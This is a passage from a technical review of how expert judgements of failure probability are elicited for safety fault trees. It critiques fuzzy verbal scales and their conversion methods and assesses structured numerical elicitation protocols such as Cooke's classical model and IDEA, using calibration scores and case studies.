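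The gaps were larger for individual events. Bekbaki and colleagues report a maximum difference of 4.38 times, but their figures for an event that every expert rated "very low" differ by more than that, since the formula gives 3 in ten billion on one scale and 0.53 in ten billion on the other. They consider 4.38 acceptable, but they judge it against a low standard, a study of a refuelling station for liquefied petroleum gas in which two fuzzy approaches with two different groups of experts gave results several hundred times apart for one event. They acknowledge that they had no real failure data to compare with either set of results.

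The test also left out the choice of defuzzifier, which matters most. Three of the experts rated the blower "high" and the technician rated it "very high". With the area technique, these ratings give 0.00032 per year on the five-word scale and 0.00045 on the six-word scale. With the centroid, they give 0.032 and 0.043. Changing the number of words therefore changes the result by about a third, while changing the defuzzifier changes it by a factor of about 100. On the six-word scale, the blower stops once in 23 years with the centroid and once in 2,200 years with the area technique. The second figure is presumably not what four people at a plant mean by "high" or "very high".

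### Fitting the scale to the industry

A defender of the method can reply that these mismatches come from using a scale in the wrong application. Purba argues that the grading has to differ between applications, because a probability of 0.001 might be high for a nuclear accident and low for a motorcycle accident. Safety analysts should therefore build a scale for the system they are assessing, which is sensible advice. If "very high" means one in a thousand at a reactor and one in ten on a building site, no single conversion can suit both. This explains much of the gap between the centroid and the area technique.

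The thesis contains a scale made this way, so we can see how well the fitting worked. Purba assigns each of seven words a range of failure probabilities for nuclear events, then draws a triangle for each word, which the area technique converts to a probability. The last column shows the probability the triangle gives when all the experts choose that word.

| Word | Intended range, per million | Result, per million |
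|---|---|---|
| Very low | below 0.01 | 0.0000006 |
| Low | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.085 |
| Reasonably low | 0.1 to 1 | 4.4 |
| Moderate | 1 to 10 | 64 |
| Reasonably high | 10 to 100 | 340 |
| High | 100 to 1,000 | 700 |
| Very high | above 1,000 | 1,030 |

The results for the three middle words are all above their ranges, at three to seven times the upper limit. An expert who understood "moderate" exactly as Purba defined it and judged the component correctly would still get a probability at least six times too high. The top three words were meant to span a factor of more than 100, but their results are within a factor of about three of one another.

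Redrawing the triangles could repair this, since an analyst can shift each one until its result falls inside its range. But at that point the ranges are doing all the work. Once the analyst has decided that "moderate" means between 1 and 10 in a million, the expert can simply be asked to choose among the ranges, and the triangle, the defuzzifier and Onisawa's formula add nothing except an opportunity for error. Fitted words have one real advantage, which is that experts may find them easier to use. (People also attach quite different numbers to the same word, so the ranges would need to be on the questionnaire anyway.)

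To fit a scale, the analyst also needs to know how often things fail in the industry. Purba had records from reactors, but for a new kind of plant, where the method would be most useful, the analyst may not know whether "very high" should mean one in ten or one in a thousand.

### Does the ranking survive?

Kabir and Papadopoulos make a more modest case for fuzzy elicitation, that even a rough analysis shows engineers which parts of a system deserve attention. For that purpose, a conversion that gets every probability wrong by the same factor does no harm. Some evidence supports this. Purba ran one set of assumed ratings for fifteen reactor events through all five defuzzifiers, and all five put the events in the same order, although their results for one event ranged from 3 in 100 million to 15 in 10,000. At the refinery, the blower, a closed emergency valve and a blocked preheater line ranked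 first, second and third on both scales. The order differed only from fourth place down, where the contributions were too small to affect any decision. Both scales support the team's recommendation of a standby blower.

The analyst's choices do not change the order of the events as long as the triangular fuzzy numbers have similar widths and the analyst compares single events that all went through the same conversion. If any of these conditions fails, the order can change.

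Suppose two events have merged triangles of (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0, 0.45, 0.9). The second has a slightly higher peak and is much wider. With the centroid, the second is the more likely failure, at 0.0035 against 0.0023. With the area technique, the first is more likely, at 16 in a million against 4.8 in a million, because the technique lowers the second's result so much for its width. This reversal can't easily happen on the refinery scale, where the four middle words are equally wide, but it can on Purba's nuclear scale, where the triangle for "moderate" is nearly four times as wide as the one for "very high".

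When the tree contains AND gates, the ranking also depends on the overall level of the probabilities. Suppose one failure that every expert rates "fairly low" can cause the accident alone, and another route to the accident needs two independent failures that every expert rates "very high". With the centroid, the pair has a probability of 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.012, about five times that of the single failure. With the area technique, the pair has a probability of 0.6 in a million and the single failure 16 in a million, so the single failure is 27 times as likely. A conversion that lowers every probability moves combinations down the ranking because the reduction applies to each probability being multiplied. An engineer who could fund only one improvement would therefore choose a different one depending on the conversion.

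The third case is the most common in practice, because most fault trees include both judged and recorded probabilities. If the tank's power supply has a recorded failure probability of 0.0001, the alarm is seven times as likely to fail as the power supply under the centroid technique and about one-fiftieth as likely under the area technique. Bekbaki and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating all 32 events in words, including those with published rates. This keeps the comparison fair but discards the published data.

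Sometimes the level matters in its own right, and how much it matters depends on the rest of the fault tree. If the operator's chance of missing the alarm is known to be 0.1 and the valve's yearly failure probability is 0.02, the yearly probability of an overflow is about 0.002 whichever defuzzifier the analyst applies to the alarm, because the operator misses the alarm far more often than the alarm fails. But if there is no record of the operator's errors either, and the experts call the chance of a missed alarm "fairly high", the tank overflows once in about 4,800 years with the centroid and once in about 420,000 years with the area technique. If the company tolerates one overflow in 10,000 years, an analyst using the centroid tells it to install a second alarm, and an analyst using the area technique tells it that the tank is fine, even though both used the same experts, words and fault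 tree.

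## What distorts the words that experts choose?

The calculations so far used the analyst's scale, which gives every expert's "low" the same triangle. If two engineers mean different things by "low", no choice of defuzzifier will correct the result. Psychologists have spent decades measuring what people mean by such words, but they have mostly studied words for probability, such as "likely" and "doubtful", and usually with students and members of the public rather than engineers.

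### What a word means to one person

Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, tested whether a membership function can describe what a word means to one person. To show probabilities without numbers, they used spinners, discs divided into two coloured sectors of varying size. Each person saw a word and two spinners, and indicated which spinner the word described better and by how much. From many comparisons, they calculated a grade for each probability, and these grades formed a curve for the word. They then reversed the task, showing one spinner and two words, and the curves predicted the answers well. The curves differed a great deal from person to person, but each person's were stable.

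*Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) measured membership curves for five phrases with each of 20 graduate students, in two sessions generally a day or two apart. Results from the two sessions correlated at 0.86 on average, but even the shape of the curve varied between students. Of 40 curves for "possible", 22 rose to a peak and fell again, 6 only rose, 3 only fell, and 9 had no sensible shape. These results are good evidence for Zadeh's idea that a vague word works like a fuzzy set, but they support a separate fuzzy set for each person. Rapoport and colleagues consider it meaningless to average the curves of different people. The standard fuzzy procedure is odder, because it gives every expert a copy of the analyst's curve and then averages the copies.

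People also interpret modifiers differently. Zadeh suggested that "very" squares every membership grade, which narrows the curve. A model of this kind fitted the responses of 7 of the 20 students. No available model described the effect of "rather", which is similar in meaning to the "fairly" used on many safety scales.

*Processing Linguistic Probabilities* (Budescu and Wallsten, 1995) reviews this research and reports that people agree most on words at the ends of the probability scale and around an even chance, and least on the words in between. People even rank the words in different orders. When 20 people described 11 probabilities in their own words, they used 111 different phrases. Professional training may help, since in one study physicians agreed with one another more than parents of young children did.

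Rapoport's spinners showed only probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95, because nobody can judge a sector that covers a ten-thousandth of a disc. The curves therefore show that people differ over what "unlikely" means for everyday chances, but not how far they differ over the rare failures in a fault tree.

### Official scales and their readers

Giving words fixed meanings does not ensure that people read them that way. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from a report and estimate the probability each was meant to convey. Among people who saw only words, 53% of the best estimates fell outside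 the official range. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, and a quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Nearly two-thirds put at least two of the words in the wrong order.

Some of the sentences were awkward, such as one stating that it was very unlikely that heat waves would *not* become more frequent. But readings did not differ systematically between sentences with the same word, so the grammar is probably not the main cause. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study of almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages, in which people in every sample also read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took one "very likely" statement to mean around 70%.

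Readers of medicine leaflets also misjudge words for rare events. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18.0% on average, compared with 2.1% for those who read the equivalent number. In a survey of 1,003 English adults, 84% thought that a "very common" mild side effect affected more than one person in ten, and 81% thought the same of a "common" one. The two words meant almost the same to these readers. On the refinery scale, by contrast, moving up one word multiplies the failure probability by at least three.

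Budescu and Wallsten describe an experiment in which one person saw a spinner and described it in words, and another had to bet using only that description. The people who received the words generally gave them values closer to 0.5 than the people who chose them did. In fuzzy elicitation the expert chooses the words and the analyst receives them, so an analyst who draws the triangle for "low" may well put it too near the middle.

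Professionals who share a vocabulary also disagree about what its words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (Ebert, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 19 of the 24 forecasters at the Scottish Avalanche Information Service, whose warnings use phrases such as "triggering is likely". The forecasters estimated how many of 100 slopes would avalanche if triggering is "likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and 10 of the 19 said 50 or fewer. For "possible", the answers ranged from 2 to 50. The forecasters' average for "likely" was 48, almost the same as the average of 50 among hillwalkers and skiers, so similar averages can hide an eightfold difference between two forecasters.

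### "Low" for a pump and "low" for a reactor vessel

An engineer might use "low" for both the yearly chance that a cooling pump stops and the yearly chance that a reactor vessel bursts. The engineer is thinking of other pumps when judging the pump and might mean one in a hundred, but might mean one in a million for the vessel. The refinery scale, with the centroid and Onisawa's formula, converts both judgements to 0.00022, which would be 45 times too low for the pump and 220 times too high for the vessel.

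Experiments support the idea that people adjust the meaning of a probability word to how common the event is. Readers take "probable" snow in the North Carolina mountains to mean a higher probability in December than in October. Budescu and Wallsten report an average shift of more than 0.11 across nine such words. The shift was smaller for low words such as "improbable", which safety analysts mostly need, but even a small shift on a scale from 0 to 1 can change an estimate by an enormous factor when the true figure is one in ten thousand.

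Official definitions do not stop a word's meaning from shifting with context. American weather forecasters may use the word "chance" for rain only when its probability is 30% to 50%. When researchers asked weather forecasters what "chance" meant in other settings, their answers averaged 39% for a twisted ankle being sprained rather than broken, and 18% for a flu shot having life-threatening effects. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that nobody can legislate meanings. The forecasters were judging events outside their field, so the results do not show that they misuse the word for rain. But safety panels are often in the same position, because the same people have to judge valves, software and night-shift operators with one list of words.

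The number of possible outcomes also affects which word an expert chooses. "Even chance" fits 50% best when there are two outcomes and 25% when there are four. An expert who knows that a valve can stick open, stick closed, leak or respond too slowly may therefore rate one of these failures "high" because it is the most frequent of the four, even if the valve hardly ever fails.

The evidence on severity is less consistent. In one set of medical scenarios, people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the consequences were worse. Another study found the reverse, and in a third, cancer patients interpreted the words the same way whether the side effect was illness or death. Severe illnesses are also rarer, so researchers find it hard to separate the effects of severity and rarity. Ebert and colleagues suggest that an avalanche forecaster might regard even a 10% chance as too dangerous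 to call "unlikely". If engineers reason like this, they will choose a word that implies a higher probability for a failure that could kill someone, and an analyst who then multiplies the probability by the consequences will count the severity twice.

Purba's advice to fit the scale to the industry helps only partly, because one fault tree can contain both the pump and the vessel. The analyst would need a separate scale for each class of event, or would have to state the comparison in the question ("low compared with other pumps of this type"). The second option requires the analyst to know how often other pumps fail.

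### Anchors, frames and the middle of the scale

People who estimate a number tend to stay near any figure they have just seen, an effect called anchoring. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65 before people estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimates were 25% and 45%, respectively. A questionnaire that uses a word scale contains no figures to act as anchors, but experts can still anchor on something they remember, such as last month's breakdown.

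The answer scale is probably an anchor as well. Ebert and colleagues asked the avalanche forecasters how likely a person crossing a steep slope was to trigger an avalanche at each of the five official danger levels. The average answers were 3%, 17%, 42%, 64% and 82%. The danger is supposed to rise exponentially from level to level, but the answers rose in roughly equal steps. They were also far too high. Ebert and colleagues cite research that puts the upper limit for the middle level at about 1%, on a fresh slope without precautions. The slider accepted only whole numbers from 0 to 100, which made small answers awkward, and answering five questions in a row may lead people to spread their answers out.

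A list of words tends to make experts spread their answers in the same way, and with words the analyst has no way to notice it. Onisawa's function assumes that experts think in powers of ten. The avalanche forecasters' numbers do not fit this pattern, although the slider makes this a weak test.

Framing is the effect that different descriptions of the same chance have on how people judge it. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, a 2026 paper on a placebo cream, includes a study in which negative wording raised the perceived likelihood of side effects in three of four scenarios. A word scale does not remove this effect, because the expert still reads a question about the alarm either failing or working.

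The conversion then makes the effect of framing much worse. If the expert says the chance that the alarm *fails* is "very low", the refinery scale gives 0.0000028. If the expert says the chance that it *works* is "very high", the same scale gives 0.11, which implies that the alarm fails 89% of the time. The two answers might not match even without Onisawa's formula. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) compares 18 expressions and places positive ones such as "likely" closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, whereas the triangles for "low" and "high" are usually mirror images. The analyst should phrase every question in terms of failure.

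People who are unsure tend to choose the middle of the scale. In an experiment described by Budescu and Wallsten, 21 people judged 600 factual statements, once in numbers and once in words. They chose "0.5" more often than "toss-up", its verbal counterpart, which suggests that some used 0.5 to mean that they had no idea. Words gave them other ways to express a vague opinion. Outside the middle category, though, they were more overconfident when they answered in words than in numbers.

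Those people chose most of their own words, but an expert given a fixed safety scale can tick "medium" without having any idea of the answer. Onisawa's formula turns a score of 0.5 into a failure probability of 0.005, which looks like a considered estimate. If the expert had directly given 0.5 as the chance that an alarm fails, someone would probably have questioned it. Leaving out the middle word, as the refinery team did, makes an unsure expert lean one way or the other. A "don't know" option would let the expert answer more honestly than either scale.

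### Do experts prefer words?

Most people prefer to use words when speaking. In experiments and surveys that Budescu and Wallsten review, three of four basketball experts used words for almost every forecast, and 50 of 66 physicians preferred to state likelihoods in words. When listening, most people prefer numbers. Of 36 people who had to rank gambles using the basketball forecasts, 27 always chose to see numbers, and 38 of 64 patients also preferred numbers. Among 442 students in a survey, 65% preferred words for speaking, 70% preferred numbers for listening, and 35% held both preferences, while almost nobody preferred numbers for speaking and words for listening.

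People reasonably said that words are easier and more natural, and that numbers are more precise. Their answers also suggested that they would make the effort to use numbers when the evidence was solid or the occasion important. So advocates of fuzzy elicitation are right that the foreman would rather answer in words, but the analyst who has to act on the answer may prefer a number.

Preference is a poor guide to accuracy. Karwowski and Mital argued that judging in numbers invites more bias than judging in words, as did the psychologist Alf Zimmer in papers from 1983 and 1984. Zimmer's experiments seemed to show that people judged better in words, but the experiments offered only about five possible answers and lacked a proper comparison with numbers.

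Later researchers compared verbal and numerical judgements directly. People saw balls drawn from one of two urns and judged the chances, in words in one session and in numbers in another. Their verbal judgements varied more. Whether these were also more accurate on average depended on the defuzzifier. They were more accurate when the researchers took the peak of each person's curve, and about as accurate as the numerical ones when they took a weighted average like the centroid. Budescu and Wallsten conclude that neither mode is systematically more accurate.

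Decisions based on words were also about as good on average as decisions based on numbers, except in a task with four possible outcomes, where words did worse. But in the spinner experiment with pairs of people, the variance of the bids was 2.44 times as large with words as with numbers. This matters less to someone who places hundreds of bets, because the errors partly cancel, but an analyst has only one judgement per expert for each basic event.

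These results are about the best that can be expected from fuzzy elicitation. In the experiments that compared accuracy most carefully, people picked their own words and the researchers measured each person's curve for each word. Safety analysts usually neither let experts pick their own words nor measure their curves. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviewed research on expert judgement from several disciplines and found no evidence that fuzzy processing does better than simple ways of combining estimates.

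### Printing numbers beside the words

The simplest remedy is to print a range next to each word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In the study with 223 volunteers, this cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%. It also narrowed the range that a typical reader gave for "very likely" from 26 percentage points to 16. A separate table that readers could open with a click helped much less. It raised the share of their ranges that lay entirely within the official limits from about 6% to about 14%, so a key at the back of a questionnaire is not enough.

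Analysts can also set the ranges to match how people already interpret the words. Budescu describes a study in which researchers set new ranges from an American sample's answers and tested them on Australian and British readers. About 40% of interpretations fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the panel's own, so most still fell outside even the new ranges.

In a trial with 339 people that Yang and colleagues review, adding a verbal label to a numerical range raised people's estimates of the risk of every side effect tested, significantly so for four of them. The range alone would have served those readers better. All this evidence comes from people reading statements, and an expert filling in a form might behave differently. But it suggests that if the form has to contain words, the range should be more prominent than the words.

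### Building each expert's fuzzy number

A more ambitious remedy is to replace the common scale with curves measured for each expert using spinners, but Rapoport's students needed 75 comparisons per session for just five phrases. Asking people directly how well a word fits each spinner was quicker and gave curves of the same general shape. However, it made the words look vaguer, with higher grades than the comparisons gave in 52 of 100 cases and lower ones in only 11. The comparisons also agreed better with the students' rankings of the spinners. Because meanings shift with context, curves for "low" measured on pumps may not hold for vessels.

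Vicente, Jiménez and Mateos, in *An interactive method of fuzzy probability elicitation in risk analysis*, build the fuzzy number from two series of imaginary gambles instead of the expert's words.

1. **Bets.** The analyst offers the expert either side of a bet: win €95 if the alarm fails when needed and lose €5 if it works, or the reverse. An expert who doesn't mind which side to take is treating the chance of failure as 5/(95 + 5) = 0.05. The analyst varies the stakes and finds that the expert has no preference for any probability from 0.02 to 0.10.
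2. **Lotteries.** The analyst offers a choice between a bet on the alarm and a lottery with the same prizes and a stated chance of winning. Here the expert has no preference when that chance is between 0.03 and 0.06.
3. **Fuzzy number.** Values in both ranges get a grade of 1, and the grade falls to 0 at the outer limits. The result is the trapezoid (0.02, 0.03, 0.06, 0.10). If the two ranges did not overlap, the expert would have been inconsistent.

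(Vicente and colleagues print the formula for the bet with the winning stake on top. For the bet as they describe it, that gives the chance that the alarm works.)

The method removes the differences between people's vocabularies, and the expert, not the analyst, sets the width of the trapezoid. But it gives up the main attraction of fuzzy elicitation, which is that a foreman can just say "fairly low". Anchoring may also return, since each series of gambles must start from a figure the analyst picks.

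Vicente and colleagues add a score for the quality of a judgement, which multiplies a measure of consistency by a measure of precision. For rare events, the precision measure is nearly useless. It subtracts the average width of the trapezoid from 1, so an expert who can't tell one in ten thousand from one in a hundred still scores at least 0.99 for precision. An expert can also be consistently wrong. The paper illustrates the method with invented answers and leaves a real case to future work. Real experts might find the gambles hard to take seriously. To test whether someone thinks a vessel bursts once in a million years, the analyst would have to offer a prize of €999,999 against a loss of €1.

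## How does structured probabilistic elicitation work, and how well has it done?

In structured probabilistic elicitation, an analyst asks experts for numbers rather than words to be converted into numbers, with a range around each number to show how unsure they are. The analyst follows a written procedure that outsiders can check, and some versions also test the experts on questions with known answers. In *Expert judgement*, Goossens and Cooke trace the practice to nuclear safety. A 1975 American study of reactor risk was the first to use expert judgement extensively to fill gaps in the data, and a later one, published in 1990, was the first to attempt a carefully structured procedure.

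### Asking for percentiles

For the storage tank's high-level alarm, a study would go roughly like this:

1. The analyst defines a quantity that someone could in principle observe. "How likely is the alarm to fail?" leaves too much open. A better question is how many of 10,000 monthly tests of this model, on tanks like this one, would end in a failure. The analyst lists the conditions to assume, such as how often staff clean the sensor, and tries the questions out on one expert.
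2. The analyst recruits experts, usually between four and twenty, and trains them. They answer about five practice questions and learn how the scoring works.
3. Each expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. An expert who answers 2, 8 and 40 sees a 1-in-20 chance that the true number is below 2, an even chance that it is below 8, and a 1-in-20 chance that it is above 40.
4. The analyst combines the answers into one distribution.
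5. The analyst documents the questions, answers, reasons and calculations, so that a reviewer can repeat the work.

Eight failures in 10,000 tests is a probability of 0.0008, with a range of 0.0002 to 0.004. A Monte Carlo simulation of the fault tree can use these figures directly, without a defuzzifier or Onisawa's formula.

Experts often object that they don't know the answer. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, suggest replying that nobody does, and that an expert who is very unsure should give a very wide range. They also advise keeping each session under half a day, because experts tire after two hours.

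### Three ways to combine the answers

The main protocols differ mostly in how they turn several opinions into one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the late 1980s. In this model, the experts may meet beforehand to discuss the issues, but each answers alone. Some questions are seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions, giving the most weight to the experts who did best on the seed questions.

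In the Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, each expert first makes a private judgement. A facilitator then shows everyone the judgements and leads a discussion of why they differ, and the group agrees on a single distribution. To keep this from becoming a negotiation, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The framework has no seed questions, so the agreed distribution is not scored.

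In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately, see one another's answers, discuss them with a facilitator and then answer privately again. They don't have to agree, and the analyst averages their second answers, usually with equal weights.

Whether experts discuss the question or only answer alone matters when one of them knows something the others don't, like the technician who has opened the alarm's casing and found the sensor fouled. If they only answer alone, that knowledge affects one distribution out of several, whereas in a discussion everyone hears about it. But Rae and Alexander point out that the right estimate of a risk, unlike the right answer to a riddle, doesn't convince people as soon as someone says it, so a group may settle on the most confident opinion. They recommend that groups share information as well as estimates, draw out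 minority views and let people revise their own positions afterwards. IDEA's private second round fits this advice well.

### Scoring two experts

Suppose the technician and the chief engineer each answer ten seed questions, such as how many of 10,000 tests of an older alarm model failed. An expert's three percentiles divide the scale into four intervals. If the percentiles are right, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

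| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Technician | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Chief engineer | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.0001 |

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates

2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values in an interval, p is the expected share, and the sum runs over the four intervals. The analyst then looks the result up in a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The technician's sum is 0.0444, which gives 0.89 when multiplied by 20, and a chi-square variable exceeds 0.89 with a probability of 0.83. The chief engineer's sum is 1.057, which gives 21.1 and a probability of 0.0001. Seven of the ten true values fell outside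 the engineer's 90% ranges, when the engineer should have expected one.

The score is a rough measure. With ten questions the highest possible score is 0.83, although the exact probability would be 1, since no other result fits the expected shares more closely. The two differ because the chi-square distribution is only an approximation when there are few questions. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, accept that the approximation is not very good and that it can detect only large differences between experts. A single answer can also change the score considerably. If one true value had fallen below the technician's 5th percentile instead of just above the median, the technician's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

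The model also has an information score that rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always gives enormous ranges would rarely be wrong. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, then extends it, usually by 10% at each end, to get a background range. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than one spread evenly over the background range. It is Σ p ln(p/b), summed over the expert's four intervals, where p is the probability of an interval and b is the share of the background range it takes up.

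Suppose the background range for the older alarm runs from 0 to 200 failures. The technician answers 20, 50 and 100, so the four intervals take up 10%, 15%, 25% and 50% of the range, and the score is 0.61. The chief engineer answers 60, 70 and 80 and scores 1.76. Company records then show 42 failures, which is within the technician's range and below the engineer's.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score over the questions. If these information scores are typical, the technician gets 0.83 × 0.61 = 0.50 and the chief engineer gets 0.00017, about 2,900 times less. Weights based on rank and experience had favoured the chief engineer. Calibration dominates because it can vary by a factor of thousands between experts, while information seldom varies by more than a few times.

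The model also gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. The theory requires some cut-off so that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe. It doesn't fix the value, so the analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score. This often leaves most of the panel with no weight. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, argues that an expert with zero weight has not been rejected, because a smaller group already captures what that expert would have added. That may be true of the seed questions, but a client could reasonably worry when a safety figure rests on one expert's answers and a different result on a single seed question might have given the weight to someone else.

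### How overconfident are experts?

Most experts resemble the chief engineer more than the technician. Nane and Cooke examined 6,761 forecasts that 526 experts made in 49 studies, all on questions from their own fields with known answers. The true values fell at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions far more often than they should have. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies between 2006 and 2015 were statistically accurate.

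Asking experts for numbers does not by itself produce good ones. But if they give percentiles, an analyst can detect poor estimates by counting how many true values fall outside the ranges. Fuzzy studies rarely include such a test.

### Do scored weights beat equal weights?

Cooke and Goossens compiled results from 45 panels, in which 521 experts assessed subjects from nuclear accidents and gas pipelines to volcanoes and share options. For each panel, they compared the score-weighted combination of the experts' distributions with a plain average and with the best single expert, scoring each by calibration times information. The weighted combination beat both in 27 panels. In another 15, the best expert received all the weight, so the combination was identical to that expert's distributions. The best expert scored highest in two panels and the plain average in one.

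These figures overstate how well the weighted combination performs, because the analysts tested it on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights. Cross-validation is a fairer test, in which the analyst sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the result on the others. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights and averaging the results over every possible split (45 splits for a study with ten questions). Scored weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Scored weights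 did better in 42 of the studies, and their combined score was on average 1.63 times that of equal weights.

Scored weights improve on equal weights by giving narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for scored weights, while a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. In the 33 earlier studies, scored weights gave about twice as much information, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. Narrower ranges would help someone deciding how many spare pumps to buy, but equal weights are about as good for a safety analyst whose main fear is a range that misses the truth.

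Other researchers found a weaker advantage. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing on the same questions, examined 14 studies and found that scored weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40. These tests held back one question at a time, and Cooke objects that this method is biased against scored weights.

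Colson and Cooke explain the objection with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 0.8 and another at 0.2, and the tosses come out half heads and half tails, so the two deserve equal weight. If the analyst holds back one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives that tail a probability of 0.32 instead of 0.5. Holding back a head tilts the weights the other way, so the weights always lean against the held-back toss. The objection is sound. In the largest test, Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies and found a significant advantage for scored weights. Cooke helped produce most of the favourable counts, but the data are public.

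Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts in a panel are better than others or only luckier. They repeatedly shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and compared the shuffled panels with the real ones. Performance varied far more among the real experts than among the shuffled ones, and chance would produce such differences less than about one time in a million.

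### A reliability assessment for the Australian defence department

Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, used the classical model and IDEA together on a real problem. The Australian Department of Defence wanted to know how many of a proposed aircraft, called the "Skua" in the paper, it would lose over the fleet's lifetime. Australian forces had never flown the aircraft, so the experts had to adjust records from elsewhere. For example, given the number of Skuas a foreign air force had lost to aircrew inexperience, they had to estimate how many Australia would lose from a fleet of the same size.

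Twenty experts, ranging from new graduates to principal engineers, answered 17 questions of this kind, along with seed questions about human error, engineering and weather. For each question they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. The analysts rescaled every range to 90% confidence. The experts answered first by email and again after discussion at a two-day workshop.

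The seed questions caused trouble. Eleven of the twenty experts had seen at least one of the answers, some because they had opened links in the questionnaire that they took for background reading. The analysts could score only the other nine, on 14 seed questions. These are the results from the first round:

| | True values inside the 90% range | Calibration score | Calibration × information |
|---|---|---|---|
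| Individual experts | 36% for the median expert | Above 0.05 for only one | 0.10 at most |
| Equal weights | 93% | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Scored weights | 93% | 0.66 | 0.55 to 0.71 |

The median expert's 90% ranges contained 5 of the 14 true values. Ranges from a plain average of the experts contained 13 but were about twice as wide. Weighting the experts by their scores narrowed the averaged ranges, which still contained those 13 values.

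Discussion helped the individual experts. In the second round, eight of the nine gave ranges that contained more of the true values, typically two or three more, though six were still badly calibrated. The plain average improved only slightly, and the combinations weighted by the experts' scores got worse because the experts' ranges on the seed questions had become wider.

The analysts found no link between experts' performance and their years of experience or self-rated expertise. Nine people are too few to settle the matter, but the result does not support weighting experts by rank and length of service.

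This is one study with few scored experts, and the true answers to the 17 questions that mattered to the department are still unknown. Its most useful finding for an ordinary plant is that the cheapest step, emailing a spreadsheet to several people and averaging the distributions they returned, brought most of the benefit. Any refinery could do this.

### Do seed questions measure the right skill?

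In a 2015 exchange with Cooke, summarised by Rae and Alexander, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued that a better score on seed questions gives no reason to expect better answers to the study's actual questions. Because the answers to seed questions are already known, they think success on them depends largely on skill at describing probabilities. Someone who knows little about valves but gives sensible ranges could outscore an overconfident engineer who knows a great deal.

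Cooke replied that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think good calibration on the seed questions would disappear on the questions of interest. Each side puts the burden of proof on the other. Cross-validation partly supports Cooke, because it shows that performance on some seed questions carries over to other seed questions. It can't show the same for the questions of interest, because their true answers usually remain unknown.

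In one study, five experts at a Dutch property investor forecast office rents. The seed questions were about published rent indices for large cities, and the questions of interest were about the rents of the firm's own buildings, which became known a year later. Over all 31 questions, seed questions included, the scored weights had a calibration score of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for equal weights. However, the medians from equal weights were slightly closer to the true rents. The expert with the best ranges did not have the best central estimates. The seed questions here were much closer to the questions of interest than they would be for a valve failure that nobody has seen.

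Much therefore depends on how well the analyst chooses the seed questions. Studies have found that experts' performance on general knowledge questions does not predict their performance in their own field, so good seed questions come from that field or a neighbouring one. For instance, nobody can practically measure how a toxic plume spreads 50 km from its source, but measurements at 1 km exist and can be used for seed questions. Goossens and Cooke consider ten questions enough.

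An early study of space debris used seed questions about how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years between 1961 and 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call the choice of these seed questions unsuccessful because they did not draw on anything the experts knew.

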